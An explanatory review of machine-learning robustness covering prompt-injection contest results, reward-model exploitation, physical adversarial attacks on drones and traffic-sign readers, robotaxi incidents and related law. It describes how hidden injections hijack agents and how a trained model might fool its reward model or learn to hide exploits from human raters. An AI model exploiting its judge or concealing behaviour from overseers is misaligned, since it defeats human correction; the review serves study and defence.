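Developers can also put filters around a model to block suspicious inputs or outputs. An attacker then has to get past both the filter and the model, but the filter will also block some harmless requests. If 100 of every million requests are attacks, a filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of everything else would stop 95 attacks and refuse about 5,000 legitimate requests, or roughly 53 for every attack it caught. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but also refuse more legitimate requests. That may be acceptable for questions about biological weapons, but probably not for an assistant that reads email all day.

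A filter is usually a classifier, so the experiments by Howe and colleagues apply to it fairly directly. They suggest that making a filter bigger is not enough to make it robust. They also found that adversarial training usually maintained or improved accuracy on ordinary text, so hardening a filter need not increase wrongful refusals. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers have continued to get past proposed defenses, including filters.

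### How often prompt injection works

The largest measurements come from public contests in which people try to hijack agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or changing code. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Participants got every model to commit every type of violation the contest covered. Attacks hidden in outside material were more effective than those typed directly to the model. For breaches of confidentiality, hidden attacks succeeded 29.8 percent of the time and direct attacks 7.8 percent.

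Dziemian and colleagues ran a later contest in which participants also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of the researchers worked for companies whose models were in the contest, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but participants did not know which model they were attacking.

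A success rate of 0.5 percent offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate, and about a 59 percent chance in ten attempts at 8.5 percent. Successes in the contest kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

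Real attackers would usually succeed less often than the contestants, who could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find out or guess this information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several turns.

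Capability and robustness were only weakly correlated across the 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the more capable models and the easiest to hijack. It was one of three models that ran with reasoning on, so reasoning evidently did not make it safe. Gray Swan, the company that hosts the contest, has since run it repeatedly with new scenarios, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

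Tests from late 2026 still find large differences between models. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections in compliance documents and reports success rates of 10.7 percent against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8 percent against the much older GPT-4o, and 83.8 to 89.7 percent against three small open models. Four kinds of attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 5 percent of the time or less, so its failures must have been concentrated in the remaining kinds. The models differ in age, size, developer and training, and the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

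*INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models as agents. Injections succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs when a language model judged the results and in 15.4 percent when a fixed set of checks did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of only 3.2 percent because a spending limit cut its runs short. A buyer should therefore compare injection rates only within a single test and check that the agent could finish its work.

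### When one model judges another

FAR.AI, a nonprofit whose researchers worked on the Go experiments, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that worst-case robustness will probably continue to lag behind average ability. It was most concerned about using AI systems to train other AI systems.

Developers often can't afford to have people rate every answer a model gives during training, so they collect a limited number of ratings and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the main model to earn high scores from the reward model. If the reward model overrates certain bad answers, training pushes the main model toward those answers. This works like an attack on the reward model, though nobody intends one. FAR.AI cites reward models that gave high scores to gibberish.

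The same problem could affect more ambitious plans, in which AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult to check alone. FAR.AI rated the risk as high for these plans and for ordinary reward models. It considered the risk lower for methods that train a model to imitate human examples and for tools that only inspect a finished model, because neither does much to reward the main model for fooling its judge.

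FAR.AI subjectively estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve robustness before AI transforms society, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterward, and a 35 percent chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if many smaller failures remained. FAR.AI recommended working on training methods that work even with a flawed judge, for example by keeping the main model from querying its judges more than necessary.

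Other researchers replied that repeated correction may be enough. When the main model finds an answer that the reward model overrates, human raters will see such answers and mark them down, and developers can then update the reward model. The reward model only has to be accurate on the answers the main model currently produces. On this view, poor robustness mostly means that developers need more human ratings, and larger models have tended to learn more from each rating. Developers also penalize the main model for straying too far from its original behavior, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

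This reply depends on people noticing the bad answers in time. Defenders of FAR.AI's position doubt that raters could keep up with a model learning to do things no human can do, because it would need much more training and its answers would be harder to judge. They also worry that a model rewarded for bad behavior might, once corrected, learn to hide it better instead of giving it up. One remedy is to return the main model to an earlier checkpoint whenever raters find an exploit, then repeat the training with the corrected reward model. This would be slower, but the final model would never have been rewarded for that exploit.

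The later evidence favors FAR.AI's claim that ability alone does not bring robustness. KataGo remained beatable at superhuman strength, size protected language models unevenly, and capability was a poor predictor of which agents resisted injection. The evidence on repeated correction favors the critics more than KataGo's losses suggest. Nine rounds did not make KataGo safe against a fresh opponent with plenty of time to study a frozen copy. But a reward model that developers keep updating only has to withstand the model it is currently training, and KataGo did learn to beat each opponent it trained against. Correcting a known weakness also took much less computing power than finding it. Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much to train the attackers as to make the repairs.

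In Go, though, the final score shows every successful attack. Human raters have no such score when they judge a long proof or a large codebase, so an exploit that fools both the system and the raters would never be flagged for correction.

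## Evidence from systems in use, and the rules that followed

How often adversarial examples do harm outside the laboratory depends on how broadly one defines them. Spammers and malware authors have spent decades disguising their work to get it past automatic filters, many of which are machine learning models. Attacks happen daily if every such disguise counts as an adversarial example, but there are almost no recorded cases if the term covers only changes too small to notice.

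Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that attackers could fool only by making an invisible change to an input, and found no convincing example. One of them was Goodfellow, whose fast gradient sign method had made such changes easy to compute. The researchers asked what an attacker wants and what the altered input still has to do. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get it past the copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. A spammer who sends an advertisement as an image can design it from scratch, so there is no original it has to resemble.

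They treat the altered stop sign the same way. Anyone who wants cars to miss a sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even if no one tampers with them.

Gilmer and colleagues grant that an attacker can deny a subtle change more easily and may be able to use it for longer. But an attacker who can't make a subtle change can still make an obvious one. Well over fifty papers on defenses had assumed that the attacker starts from a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. A high score under that assumption is weak evidence that a defense will stop real attackers, who have no reason to keep to those limits.

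### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett, Lohn and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, studied how practical it would be to attack military AI systems. They imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from American cameras, radar and listening equipment whose data AI systems analyze. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

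In a test on CIFAR-10 images, secrecy gave a small classifier little protection from attack. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 8 percent when the attacker had an exact copy of the model, and to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data.

The attack was harder to carry out in front of a camera than in image files. The team designed printed patches to hide a Jeep from three detection models, with full knowledge of each. Adding patches to image files cut detection rates almost to zero. The team then drove the Jeep through high desert while a drone filmed it from as high as 400 feet. The patches disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work against surveillance aircraft, which fly much higher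 and farther away.

One of the models often labeled the Jeep a building even when no patch was present. It was trained on satellite images of urban and semi-urban areas, so the desert alone was enough to cause the error.

The team also calculated that a patch with a 99 percent success rate would fail in one video frame out of 100, which at 30 frames per second means one correct detection every 3.3 seconds. That assumes the failures are independent. Neighboring frames look almost alike, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could stay hidden for much longer.

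Crude methods often worked better than sophisticated ones. A system that identifies speakers by voice was right 82 percent of the time on unaltered recordings. A well-known adversarial attack, which adds changes a listener can't hear, lowered that to 70 percent. Plain static lowered it to 56 percent, and reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software. Zhang and colleagues also note that newer attacks on speaker recognition had worked through the air in quiet rooms, and could be nearly good enough for military use.

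The attack on radar was easier to defend against. In simulated radar images, metal reflectors placed on vehicles cut a detection model's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised its score back to 56. A real reflector would also show up as a bright spot, which might prompt someone to look more closely.

The RAND study covers only attempts to hide objects. Its reassuring conclusion does not apply to decoys, which an enemy could use to waste analysts' time, or to attackers who break into a network and alter the image files directly.

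### Traffic signs and commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign-reading system. For several years, researchers had little idea whether such attacks would work on other cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to stop a system from detecting a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public AI models and hoped they would also work on the cars.

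The team tried 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, with three runs each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67 percent. In their inventors' tests, the three attacks had an average success rate of 51.6 percent against academic models they were not designed for.

Both successes were against one car's stop-sign recognition, and that car still read speed-limit signs correctly under the same attacks. The academic results also predicted poorly which attacks would work on cars. The attack with the highest academic success rate, 89.8 percent, never fooled a car. The attack by Eykholt and colleagues had a success rate of only 18.9 percent on other academic models, yet one version of it fooled the vulnerable car in all three runs.

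Wang and colleagues suggest that memory accounts for much of the difference. Three of the four cars stored a sign after seeing it for as little as one second and kept it until they had driven past its position, even when the researchers had hidden the sign for a minute. An attacker trying to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90 percent chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only 35 percent of approaches. An attacker who wants the car to read a fake sign needs only one success, so even a 10 percent chance at each of ten moments gives a 65 percent chance overall.

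Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not store signs resisted every attack, while the car that two attacks worked on did store them. Other differences between the cars' systems must matter too, but the manufacturers keep those systems secret.

The tests were also small and run in easy conditions. The team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, and checked what the car displayed to its driver, not whether it braked. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands. The results are good evidence that an attack on one car's software often fails on another's, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who buys a particular model and develops an attack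 for it.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Organizations outside the military have to weigh the risk of attack against the price of a defense. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this into a simple formula. Suppose attacks always fool the ordinary model, the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles normal inputs, and every mistake costs the same. The robust model is then worth having only if

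loss of ordinary accuracy < share of inputs that are attacks × accuracy of the ordinary model

If the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust model may give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. Robust CIFAR-10 classifiers are about 8 points less accurate than ordinary ones of the same design. Attacks would have to make up more than 8 percent of all inputs to justify that loss.

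The answer changes greatly when an attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake. A bank may recover money that it lent to an honest customer in error, but not money that a thief has moved abroad. If each successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same 8-point loss is worth accepting once about one input in 1,100 is an attack. Both thresholds are higher in practice, because real robust models stop fewer attacks than the formula assumes and training them can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation.

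Raff and colleagues advise most companies to try cheaper measures first. A company can require customers to register with a credit card, add handwritten rules, or retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also have people check a random sample of the model's decisions, which would help to estimate the share of inputs that are attacks. The formula requires that figure, but few companies know it.

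They consider adversarial examples a realistic threat, even from outsiders with limited knowledge of the model, but rate attacks that poison training data as unrealistic for most companies. In one of their cases, researchers took apart an antivirus product made by Cylance and found text that its software associated with safe programs. Adding this text to malware made the product classify the malware as harmless. Robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home. Attackers are in the same position when a model's weights can be downloaded or a breach exposes a company's model or data.

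### What the record may be missing

Claims that attacks are rare rest partly on short public lists of incidents. Musser and colleagues checked two in September 2022. One, kept by the nonprofit MITRE, contained 15 attacks on AI systems. Only one resembled a real attack of a type that researchers study. In that case, Twitter users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages. The other list, the AI Incident Database, also had one clear case. Both cases involved data poisoning, so neither list offered a clear case of an adversarial example used to do harm.

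Musser and colleagues consider MITRE's list a severe undercount. Many security teams lack the machine learning expertise that recognizing an attack on a model can take. Companies may also prefer not to look, since a flaw in an AI system attracts more attention than an ordinary software bug. Companies that do find an attack have few trusted ways to tell others about it.

Underreporting is most plausible when a successful attack leaves no obvious sign, such as when a fraud filter approves a stolen card. It is less plausible when a road sign altered with stickers causes a crash, because investigators would examine the scene. The short lists of reported attacks are therefore better evidence that attacks on cars are rare than they are for any claim about fraud or spam.

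Language models also weaken the case for complacency. The RAND team's attackers struggled with distance, camera angles and the size of a printed patch, but someone who wants to hijack an email assistant only has to send it an email. In the public contests, attackers used ordinary text to hijack every model at least some of the time.

### Robotaxis in closed lanes

Some of the best-documented failures of systems in use involved no attacker. On November 5, 2026, three robotaxis operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, entered a construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November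 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, its second such halt in California that year, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its recall over closed freeway lanes covered all 4,488 of its vehicles. Waymo blamed "unusual circumstances" and reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). At the end of November, it was still working on a fix.

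The news reports give no technical cause. The cars may have failed to recognize cones and signs, relied on an outdated map, or detected the closure and planned badly around it. Distribution shift could explain a failure to recognize the closure or plan for it, but an outdated map would be a different kind of fault. These incidents are therefore not yet a confirmed case of the weakness that Rudner and Toner describe.

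Waymo did know about this type of situation. It had issued an earlier recall after its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) dates that recall to June. Federal regulators are also investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, because most of the violations came after the update.

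Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That claim is consistent with the closed-lane incidents, because closed lanes make up a tiny share of the millions of miles driven and so barely affect the average.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose findings Zhang and colleagues summarize, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber later changed the software to keep that record, and the board found that this change would have prevented the collision. The car already had cameras, radar and laser sensors of the kind Lohn recommended,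 but its software did not combine their data properly.

### Fitting model flaws into security law and practice

In July 2022 CSET and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center brought together security specialists, machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials to discuss whether existing law and security practice could handle flaws in AI models. When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, they usually tell the developer privately, the developer writes a patch, and the public learns of the flaw once the patch is ready.

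Musser and colleagues, who reported on the workshop, explain why models fit this process badly. Patching a model may mean retraining it, which can be expensive, lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs, or fail to remove the flaw. If a company constantly retrains its models, a flaw may disappear or change before anyone has dealt with it. It is also hard to decide what counts as an attack. For example, wearing sunglasses makes a face recognition system less accurate, but the wearer may not be trying to fool it.

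The participants still thought that existing procedures were broad enough to make separate ones unnecessary. They disagreed about how to handle flaws that nobody can patch. One argued for keeping them secret for longer because publication would help attackers, while another argued that users should know about the danger so that they could protect themselves.

They also advised against changing American anti-hacking law. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, largely concerns unauthorized access to computers, and someone who puts stickers on a stop sign does not access a car's computer. But if the stickers led to injuries, prosecutors could probably charge that person with endangerment. Wire fraud law could cover many attacks that cause financial losses.

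Companies' duties were less clear. The Federal Trade Commission might accuse a company of deception for calling a model robust despite foreseeable flaws. But courts had almost never ruled clearly on liability for poor security, even for ordinary software.

The 2021 draft of Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which Musser and colleagues quote, required high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses. It called for measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate", suited to the circumstances and the risks. The version adopted in 2024 still names adversarial examples but sets no minimum score or standard attack, so a developer has to justify its choice of defenses with a threat model.

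American guidance is mostly voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a risk management framework for AI in January 2023, and its 2025 taxonomy of attacks gives developers and buyers common names for attacks on predictive and generative models. Neither document assesses whether a particular product is secure. The workshop's participants had already found federal guidance on AI security too vague, and also wanted the government to provide test facilities and audits. They cited NIST's voluntary tests of face recognition software as an example.

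Neither the RAND study nor the workshop report cites Rudner and Toner's brief, so neither is evidence that it influenced later policy work. The workshop report does cite Toner and Acharya's survey of research to support an estimate that less than 1 percent of academic AI research is on attacks against models. The report adds that this small field concentrates too heavily on a few types of attack that may be unrealistic, such as adversarial examples.
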